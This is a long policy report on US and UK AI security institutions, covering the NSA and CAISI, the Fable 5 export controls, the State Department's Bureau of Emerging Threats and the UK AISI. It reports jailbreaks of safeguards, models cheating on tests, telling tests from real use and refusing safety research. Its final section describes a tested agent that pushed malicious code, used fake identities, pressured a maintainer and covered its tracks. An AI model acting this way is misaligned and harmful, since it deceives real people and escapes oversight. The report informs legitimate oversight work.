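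Only the third stage is really voluntary. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that NSA makes the designation using a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" but gives developers no right to see them. It also does not require any report to Congress or the public.

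Three days later Trump signed a companion memorandum on the use of AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives NSA's AI Security Center 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. The center can share intelligence about threats, join a company's own testers in attacking models, and help the company vet its staff and secure its data centres. One aim is to stop outsiders from copying American models through distillation. NSA's director and the director of national intelligence must submit standard methods for testing AI in national security.

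Because NSA collects foreign intelligence, its AI Security Center can help a developer in ways that CAISI cannot. CAISI can measure whether a model writes working exploits. NSA staff can also compare the model's abilities with the methods that foreign services already use, and they may know who is trying to steal the model and how. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organisation that places technical experts in government, reports that the center works with CAISI on evaluations and advises on running commercial models on the most secret networks. CAISI's formal role was much smaller. The order mentions NIST only as a body to consult, and the memorandum gives the Commerce Department no task.

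### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Its main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like dangerous cyber work. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the blocked abilities.

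On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that the safeguards could fail. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), published by Politico, reconstructs what followed. Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others met the next morning. About half a dozen senior officials then joined three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged the company to withdraw Fable. Amodei replied that the bypass was narrow. A White House official said that the administration had consulted NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

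Accounts of the warning differ. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Officials said they had spent hours trying to persuade the company. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees in the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick told Amodei that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

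The technical case for such a drastic step looks weak, because the gap Amazon found in Fable's safeguards probably gave attackers nothing new. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find flaws in software, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also called the government's response disproportionate, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Other security experts made the same point about rival models in an open letter.

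Officials may have had other reasons. In early June they had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign company had access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House said the company had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, while a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had withdrawn the access without needing to be threatened. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also links the June controls to fear of China. Comparing Fable with weaker models would not settle that concern. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of AI may also have contributed, although the president's adviser David Sacks denied this.

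### What CAISI contributed to the decision

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. When asked whether the export control bureau had done its own analysis, he named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the controls and said the law did not require them to.

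Transformer describes CAISI's role as peripheral. The centre seems to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but CAISI's evaluations appear to have had little influence. Both accounts could be true if CAISI supplied an assessment but the officials on the calls relied mainly on Amazon's report and the NSA's reading of it. CAISI has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether they supported a withdrawal. Cai and Haslett name eight officials, including Kessler, who met or joined the calls that day. None of the eight was from CAISI.

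The Commerce Department's legal authority was also uncertain. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes two ways the letter broke with past practice. The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. It had also told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A software company with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the letter went beyond the department's powers.

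The executive order did not prevent any of this, because its licensing clause limits only what officials may do under that section of the order, and Lutnick acted under export control law.

### The models return, and OpenAI waits

CAISI had more influence once the models were offline. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and Fall held technical meetings with them and with other officials. Anthropic believed it had already fixed the problem. CAISI and NSA tested the changes and rejected them as inadequate, a US official told Axios. Anthropic then made further fixes. The final classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

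Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the official's account, unless CAISI thought the safeguards strong overall and still wanted this particular gap closed. Either way, the testers helped set the conditions for the models' return, but the timing depended more on politics. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access, according to Transformer, and the heads of several agencies had to agree. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

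Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in its launch announcement that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

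CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved it. A White House official replied in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". This is legally correct, but OpenAI had just watched its main rival lose two models for almost three weeks. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June order. A developer can still refuse, but it may then receive an export control letter.

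### Should a civilian agency or an intelligence agency run the tests?

The order started a dispute over who should test models by giving NSA the deciding role. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. OpenAI also publicly asked for a more central role for CAISI. Developers have practical reasons to prefer CAISI, which already shares its results with them. They also benefit commercially from a tester that cannot block a release or publish freely, so OpenAI's position is not strong evidence that CAISI would be the better judge.

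When tests are classified, a civilian body cannot use the results to warn a hospital or a foreign ally without clearance, and it cannot turn the test into a standard for others to apply. It also loses outside criticism. In June, Anthropic and independent experts could dispute Amazon's finding because they had the report and could try the same tasks on other models. If NSA had reached the same conclusion from a classified benchmark, nobody outside could have checked whether Fable was more dangerous than models already on sale.

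Supporters of the NSA's role reply that the government needs the agency's knowledge of real attacks. Senator Budd accepted this even while asking the White House to let CAISI continue. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the order as the beginning of the institutions that more capable models will require. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO starts the next phase of AI cybersecurity policy* describes a shift from public discussion of AI safety towards operational assessment of what a model could do to a real network.

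Keeping test tasks secret also prevents developers from training models on them and attackers from learning from them. This doesn't justify classifying the results, and CAISI already publishes scores from benchmarks whose questions it keeps private. Classifying results makes sense where they would reveal an unrepaired flaw in an American system or show a foreign service which of its methods NSA knows about. For most models, a public score and a classified annex would probably be enough.

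NSA's expertise also covers only part of the problem. The benchmark measures cyber abilities, and testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen requires different testers. Horizon suggests the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have classified facilities and expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had already named the department, the military and the intelligence agencies as possible places for such tests in mid-2025.

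In practice the administration has not given the work to a single body. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 a month after the order and produced its October incident guidance with NSA and CISA. The new Super Intelligence Force is meant to coordinate policy. Coordination was needed in June, when Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross too slow, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). But a coordinating body settles little unless it also decides whose test results count. The safety pact of September 2026 was voluntary, so it gave testers no legal right to see a model.

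### What officials foresaw and what they had not prepared

NCSC warned in May 2025 of models' growing ability to attack computers, and the AI Action Plan called for national security evaluations two months later. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, counts more than a year of warnings before Mythos and argues that the government was still largely unprepared. It cites the hastily formed task force, the improvised meeting with the banks and CISA's lack of access.

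The warnings described a trend but gave no date, and they could not have identified the model or the company. Officials could still have agreed in advance which agencies get a dangerous model first, who speaks to the developer, and which law to use if a model has to be withdrawn from the market. Instead, they worked these things out by telephone in a day in June.

They also lacked a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each one on four points:

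- how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same work. Officials might still have acted because of China, but they would have had to give that as the reason. An obvious weakness of the scale is that developers would be grading failures in their own products, so an independent tester such as CAISI would have to check the scores.

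IFP partly blames a lack of money. It estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the Action Plan, compared with about $15 million in 2026. The administration's request for 2027, prepared before Mythos appeared, was $27 million. More money would pay for more and faster tests. It might have let CAISI compare Fable with older models before the afternoon of 12 June, though no one on the calls would have been obliged to ask for the result.

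## The US State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats

The US State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET) tries to anticipate how adversaries will use new technology and to work out a diplomatic response. It starts from the adversaries (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist organisations), whereas CAISI and NSA start from a model and test what it can do. ET covers satellites and undersea cables as well as AI.

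Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the bureau in 2025 as part of a plan to reorganise the department. Before its formal launch, Anny Vu, the diplomat who runs it, spoke for the bureau at a security conference in Munich and called for "imposing real costs" on hostile hackers, according to The Record's *US needs to impose ‘real costs’ on bad actors*. The department formally notified Congress in March 2026, and ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* then gave the first detailed account of the bureau. On the day of the notification, the White House published an AI policy framework that asks Congress not to create new agencies to regulate AI. The bureau is compatible with that request because none of its announced duties involves regulating AI companies.

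### Five offices and a very wide remit

ET has five offices, which cover cybersecurity, critical infrastructure security, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. AI probably belongs mainly to the Office of Disruptive Technology, because the department's spokesperson used "disruptive technology" to refer to "AI and quantum". The Office of Threat Assessment's name suggests that it produces full threat assessments, but the department has not said who reads the office's judgements or how often it produces them.

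The fullest official account comes from Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control and international security, who oversees ET and four other bureaus. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) told a Senate committee that the department had previously failed to anticipate how adversaries could turn new technology into weapons. He called ET's remit "unbounded in terms of domain". He gave the bureau two tasks on AI, which were to promote American AI security as the international "gold standard" and to impose costs on adversaries who misuse AI systems. Both tasks are ways of responding to threats and don't require forecasting them.

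Job notices give a similar impression. In one, the State Department sought an officer to develop foreign policy on emerging threats, recommend solutions and represent the bureau at meetings. The officer needed a Top Secret clearance and the ability to work with the intelligence agencies. In another, the department described ET as advising the secretary of state on cyber threats, space, disruptive technologies and infrastructure abroad. Neither post requires technical training in AI, but both are in the bureau's front office, so the specialists may work elsewhere. Both posts are open mainly to current department employees, which rules out most engineers from AI companies.

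The bureau's first leaders are diplomats too. Vu was previously in charge of the US embassy in Beijing and served on the National Security Council staff during Trump's first term, according to the Space Symposium's *Anny Vu*. JNS's *State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* reported that two other senior appointees came from posts dealing with Latin America and with Afghanistan and Pakistan. Vu's knowledge of China is clearly useful for judging an adversary's intentions, but ET will probably depend on other agencies to assess what an adversary's AI can do, because that takes a different skill.

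### Money, staff and results

At the launch, the department did not disclose a budget or headcount or explain how ET would work with CISA and NSA, according to Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. A month later, the State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) provided some of the missing budget information. These are the figures for ET and some of its neighbours, in millions of dollars. They exclude most security spending and the salaries of American staff, which the department pays from a central account.

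| Part of the department | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Threats | – | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Cyberspace and Digital Policy | 6.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Arms Control and Nonproliferation (two bureaus in 2025) | 30.0 | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| Shared executive office for DiNanno's bureaus | – | 11.2 | 19.0 |
| Intelligence and Research | 11.0 | 13.2 | 20.5 |

ET's 11% drop between 2026 and 2027 may not be a real cut. The department attributes such decreases to a change in the baseline it used for 2026, and describes the request as enough to "sustain current operations". It also asks for $7.8 million, twice ET's own request, for more secure rooms where DiNanno's bureaus can handle the most sensitive intelligence. Staff need such rooms to make full use of their clearances.

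The size of ET's staff is still unknown. The department wants $9.2 million for 32 new civil service posts, some of them for ET, but does not say how many. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, estimates that ET is smaller than the bureau the department planned in 2019, which was to have 80 staff and $20.8 million. AFPI's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* acknowledges that little is known about ET's operations. Comparing the two budgets does not show whether ET is smaller, because the 2019 figure may include salaries and ET's does not.

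There is little evidence of results either. The one concrete example in DiNanno's testimony was an inspection of China's Zhongshan station in Antarctica to check its compliance with the Antarctic Treaty. It was the first American inspection there since 2012. DiNanno named no AI threat that the bureau had spotted early and no assessment that had changed a decision. The changes visible since then concern the budget and recruitment. If ET writes classified forecasts, outsiders cannot judge their quality.

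### Earlier attempts

The department has been trying to organise this work for years. In 2018 the Republican-controlled House objected to Secretary of State Rex Tillerson's plan to abolish the post of cybersecurity coordinator, the country's top cyber diplomat. The House passed a bill to restore and strengthen the post, a former House staffer recalled in CyberScoop.

In June 2019 the department told Congress that it wanted a Bureau of Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies. *State Reviews Plans for New Tech Bureau* (Bugos, 2021) describes a remit much like ET's, from AI and quantum science to outer space, and says the bureau was also to sit under the arms control under secretary. Its 80 staff were to come from two existing offices, one for cyber issues and one for emerging security challenges. Eliot Engel, the Democrat who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, put a hold on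 the plan because he thought the new bureau too narrow. He wanted one body to handle security, economic interests and internet freedom, as a bipartisan bill proposed.

In September 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the State Department had not involved other federal agencies in its planning, although it has to coordinate with them on cyber diplomacy. GAO warned of fragmented and duplicated work.

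Secretary of State Mike Pompeo approved the bureau anyway on 7 January 2021, thirteen days before the administration left office. Four members of Congress from both parties, who had served on a cyber policy commission, asked the incoming president to stop it. They argued that it would "reinforce existing silos", according to GovWin IQ's *State Department Creates a New Cybersecurity and Emerging Technologies Bureau*. AFPI writes that the bureau was established in 2021, but GAO reported on 28 January that the department had not yet established it. The new secretary, Antony Blinken, put the plan under review.

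The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, created in 2022, was closer to Engel's idea. Its remit went beyond security, and its head reported to the deputy secretary of state. The Biden administration also created a special envoy to coordinate policy on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. Rubio's 2025 plan again separated the security work from the rest by moving the 2022 bureau under the economic under secretary and placing a new bureau, ET, on the arms control side. The older bureau still exists, with a smaller budget and added duties for science and technology.

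The department had an office for emerging security challenges by 2019 and later an envoy for emerging technology, which makes it hard to accept DiNanno's claim that nobody there was anticipating such threats before. The department may have done this work badly, but DiNanno gave no example of a threat it missed.

### What diplomats can do with a threat assessment

If an intelligence agency discovers that a foreign service is using AI to look for weaknesses in another country's power grid, it can brief ministers and its closest partner agencies. Diplomats can then protest formally to the government responsible, persuade other countries to join in sanctions, or negotiate limits on what states may attack. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued for this diplomatic role when the 2022 bureau opened. He said in the institute's *State Department launches cyber bureau amid rising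 global tensions* that the FBI and CISA already worked with their counterparts abroad, but diplomats could help develop norms about "what should and should not be done".

The Antarctic inspection relied on access that only diplomacy can provide. A satellite can photograph a research station from above, but American inspectors could visit openly because a treaty gives them the right. No treaty gives anyone a similar right to inspect a foreign AI laboratory, so this method cannot be used for AI until countries negotiate one.

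ET might be able to use other arms control methods sooner. DiNanno told the senators that the arms control bureau had made more than 100 formal requests to foreign governments to stop shipments that could help hostile countries build missiles. ET could make similar requests about AI chips or stolen model weights if someone can tell it which shipment or company to ask about.

The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries issued warnings in June 2026 without a foreign ministry, so close allies have less need of one for that purpose. ET could be more useful with governments outside that group. DiNanno mentioned countries in the Western Hemisphere that host Chinese space infrastructure. Such a government may have to choose between a Chinese contract and American goodwill, and an embassy can discuss both the threat and what the government would lose by refusing the contract.

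But many of the tools belong to other parts of the department. The economic bureau is to receive $11.8 million, three times ET's whole request, to expand its work on sanctions. The arms control bureau is in charge of President Trump's proposal to use AI to verify the ban on biological weapons. ET therefore often has to persuade colleagues in other bureaus before it can influence anyone abroad.

Schwartz and Wier (2025), both former State Department officials who worked on nonproliferation, explain why that has been difficult in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration’s Plans for Reorganizing the State*. They write that the department gives more weight to its regional bureaus than to those that work on a subject such as arms control. In its last days, for example, the Biden administration removed three Indian nuclear organisations from an export control list, which they believe a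 stronger arms control under secretary might have prevented. The department could likewise disregard a warning about AI if acting on it would upset an important partner.

Schwartz and Wier nevertheless supported this part of the reorganisation. The under secretary now also oversees counterterrorism and law enforcement assistance, and DiNanno expected to direct almost $9 billion of foreign aid from the 2025 budget. Control over that much aid gives foreign governments good reason to listen to the under secretary. Schwartz and Wier doubted whether the under secretary had enough staff to use this influence, because the office was the smallest of any under secretary's in 2024 and the next-smallest was almost 50% larger.

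When one bureau both assesses threats and responds to them, officials who already favour sanctions may see more evidence of a threat that justifies them. The department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research could check for this bias, and AFPI reports that ET works closely with it. But if that bureau writes the assessments, ET's Office of Threat Assessment needs a distinct job, such as turning them into options for diplomats.

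### Overlap and lost capacity

ET overlaps most obviously with the cyber bureau created in 2022. DiNanno said that ET leads the department's work on national security threats in cyberspace "alongside" that bureau. A month later, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) heard that the cyber bureau's next ambassador would also counter competitors such as China and help allies respond to cyber threats. A foreign minister whose country's power grid had been hacked could reasonably call either bureau. Within days of ET's launch, a former official warned in Inside Cybersecurity's *Ex-cyber diplomat* (2026) that ET might conflict with the existing structure.

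Chris Painter, the top US cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, had objected to the other half of the change, telling Cybersecurity Dive in 2025 that hard security issues would "likely get less attention" under the economic under secretary. ET partly addresses this objection by assigning those issues to security officials, which recreates the division between security and economics that Congress had resisted in 2019.

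Industry specialists doubted that diplomats could keep up. David Small, a board member of the security company Xcape, told Computer Weekly that firms should keep CISA as their main contact and expected ET to focus on sanctions and treaties. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought it right to treat AI, cyber and space as part of the same strategy as conventional and nuclear weapons. But Krell pointed out that adversaries were already using the "emerging" technologies, and that ET would have to work faster than the State Department usually does.

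Other critics argue that the department was cutting existing capacity while building new capacity. During the reorganisation, it lost staff through resignations and layoffs and merged its two arms control bureaus. Current and former officials expected the merger to reduce capacity, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*. DiNanno replied that the two bureaus had often worked against each other. Schwartz and Wier worried about the job cuts but agreed that the merger itself would do little harm.

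The budget figures only partly support the critics. The two old arms control bureaus had $30.0 million in 2025, while their successor and ET together had $22.7 million in 2026. Some of the difference may have gone to the new shared executive office, which also serves other bureaus. Staff numbers before and after the change would be better evidence, but the department has not published them for ET.

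### Should Congress write the bureau into law?

AFPI, which argues that a small office could have foreseen AI's demand for energy years ago, wants Congress to authorise ET by statute. Rubio created the bureau through a reorganisation, and AFPI's main concern is that a later secretary could reverse it. AFPI also thinks this uncertainty makes it harder to attract staff and funding. A change of administration was enough to stop the 2019 plan, which supports AFPI's main concern. But that plan also had opponents in both parties, and a law passed by one party might only delay the same outcome.

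AFPI also asks for what it calls interagency "levers", because a legal basis would not make other agencies pay attention. It recommends giving ET powers like those it proposes for CAISI. These include sending a quarterly report, with a classified annex, to cabinet members, the national security adviser and congressional committees. AI companies could submit confidential reports to ET on where the technology is going, and ET would help decide what the intelligence agencies should find out about foreign AI projects. This last power would probably help ET most, because it does not collect its own intelligence and otherwise has to work with whatever the agencies have gathered.

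The U.S. House of Representatives' *To provide for the International Security Affairs authorities of the Department* (2025), a draft bill from the Foreign Affairs Committee, would require the secretary of state to establish the bureau and would authorise an assistant secretary to lead it. The assistant secretary would advise on autonomous weapons, engineered bioweapons and new uses of AI, and would lead diplomacy on quantum technology and on threats in space, under the sea and in the polar regions. The draft authorises "the funds necessary" for 2026 and 2027 without naming a sum, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Its provisions on the bureau do not require regular reports to other agencies or give the bureau a say over intelligence collection.

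## The UK AI Security Institute

AISI has no more legal power over developers than CAISI. But Bloomberg calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). AISI also publishes far more than the State Department's new bureau, so outsiders can judge much of its work.

### From taskforce to institute

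The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023. The taskforce became a permanent institute that November, and AISI describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. By February 2024 it had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford University, hired 23 researchers in about four months and begun testing models before release. In May 2024 it reported a technical team of more than 30 and announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the developers whose models it tests.

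The Labour governments that followed kept and expanded the institute. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called it "a global asset" and gave Sunak the credit, according to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Support from both main parties probably explains much of AISI's growth, since a change of government did not force it to start again.

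AISI took on new work on crime when it changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025. It began to publish on how criminals might use AI, on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and on how far models help with fraud. It also continued to study older subjects, such as how to keep advanced systems under human control and how AI models persuade people. It published a large study of persuasion in the journal *Science* in December 2025.

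### Money, staff and pay

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its annual report, DSIT (2026) allocates the institute £240 million from its research budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30. This averages £60 million a year, or about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound, which fits ABC News' figure of eight times CAISI's budget. The allocation is only 0.4% of the department's research budget. AISI leads the world in funding mainly because other governments spend so little on this work.

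AISI may receive more money from the November 2026 budget, which added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives no separate figure for AISI.

DSIT put the institute's technical staff at over 100 in July 2026, about three times as many as in May 2024. AISI pays less than the private sector but has still attracted some of the best researchers, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). One likely reason is that it can offer them access to unreleased models from several competing companies, which no single developer can. If so, losing that access would also make recruiting harder.

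### Links to the prime minister and the cyber agency

By the summer of 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, and also security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, a newer body that leads the government's wider work on AI. AISI's findings can therefore reach the prime minister through one person. Transformer also reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, NCSC's parent agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025.

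AISI and NCSC have published advice on how defenders can use frontier models. They have also studied whether the rules for reporting software flaws would work for jailbreaks. Under those rules, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maker, who then has time to fix it before anyone makes it public. The two organisations complement each other, because AISI has access to the models and NCSC knows the attackers and their targets.

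This closeness to government could pressure AISI to soften its findings, as critics fear will happen to CAISI under the White House. There is less sign of this in Britain so far. Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter in which it warned him about AI in November, and the institute published an account of its worst mistake in August.

### Tests, tools and grants

AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by mid-2026 and had access agreements with the major developers. Like CAISI, it runs models without the developer's filters to measure capability and with the filters to test safeguards. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. Its red team, which plays the attacker, also tests the systems that AI companies use to monitor models inside their own organisations.

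One safeguard meant to survive the release of a model's weights is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and found that it removed the dangerous knowledge without much harm to the models' other knowledge. But the protection may not last, because someone who downloads the model can train it further on the missing material.

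AISI also tests alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that this is harder than measuring capability because the tester has to find out whether a model will misbehave given the chance, not just whether it could. In one set of tests, the researchers had four frontier models work as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research. They confirmed no sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to do the research. The models could also often distinguish a test from real work, so their good behaviour in the tests is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems.

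The institute's most widely used product is probably Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which it released in April 2024. Inspect handles the prompts, the tools a model may use and the scoring, so a tester only has to write the tasks. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Shared software makes it easier to repeat another laboratory's test, but an error in Inspect could affect all its users. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests, software for containing agents during a test, and tools for reading long records of what an agent did.

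AISI also funds outside research. In 2024 it invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 for work on making society more resilient to AI, and 20 applicants received them. The Alignment Project, a larger fund with several partners, announced 60 grants in February 2026 and had £27 million in total. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against expanding this funding role much further. They think AISI's technical staff are its most important asset and that becoming a research funder would stretch them.

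### How fast models are improving

AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It combined results from two years of tests on over 30 models to show general trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The technology news site DIGIT reported these findings:

- Models' success rate on cyber tasks at apprentice level rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025.
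- In 2025 a model for the first time completed an expert-level cyber task, which can require up to ten years of experience.
- Models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, against less than 5% two years earlier.
- The length of some cyber tasks that models can complete on their own was doubling about every eight months.

The last figure soon became outdated. In May 2026 AISI wrote that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Small changes in the doubling time have a large effect on growth. If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/*d*) in two years, which is eightfold for a doubling time of eight months and 64-fold for four months.

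In April 2026 AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and greater improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Within weeks AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks from beginning to end. Restricting one company's model may therefore give defenders less time than officials hope.

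The numbers warrant caution, partly because the doubling rate comes from what AISI itself calls a "narrow" set of cyber tasks. AISI also found that scores depend on how much computation a model is allowed. When it raised the limit that evaluators usually set, models solved harder tasks and the apparent rate of progress at the frontier changed. An attacker with money and patience could therefore get better results than the published scores suggest. Cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations, instead makes scores too high. It is unclear which error is larger, so the direction of the trend is much more certain than its exact speed.

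### What AISI's findings have changed

In the best-documented case, AISI's directors sent the prime minister a warning on 29 November 2026 and published it the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

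Burnham then announced an AI committee of the cabinet, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027:

- Humans should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and to intervene.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks.
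- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

He told the committee that AISI and conversations with other leaders had prompted his intervention. But the letter arrived only a day before he spoke, and he had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He had also just talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and officials suspected AI had aided a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. AISI's advice clearly shaped what he said, but he might have acted without the letter. None of the four principles is yet a legal duty.

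In a second, less certain case, the government announced in October that AISI and NCSC were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and that it would look at how to report near misses. AISI had had a near miss in July, but the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) does not give it as the reason. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents that summer.

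There is less evidence that AISI has changed what developers do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and OpenAI and Anthropic have listed some of them in the documents that accompany their models. A company that lists a vulnerability has probably tried to fix it. But to show AISI's effect, it would also have to publish what it changed and whether the same attack still worked afterwards.

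### The July 2026 cyber test

In July 2026 AISI compared two of its simulated company networks, an old one and a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. The testers had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations outside the simulation.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI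 has found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs. This rate is not a reliable estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

The agents began these actions on 25 July. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. No one had been watching the runs live. In some runs, an error in the instructions had made the intended solution appear impossible, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had assumed that models with safety training did not need that instruction.

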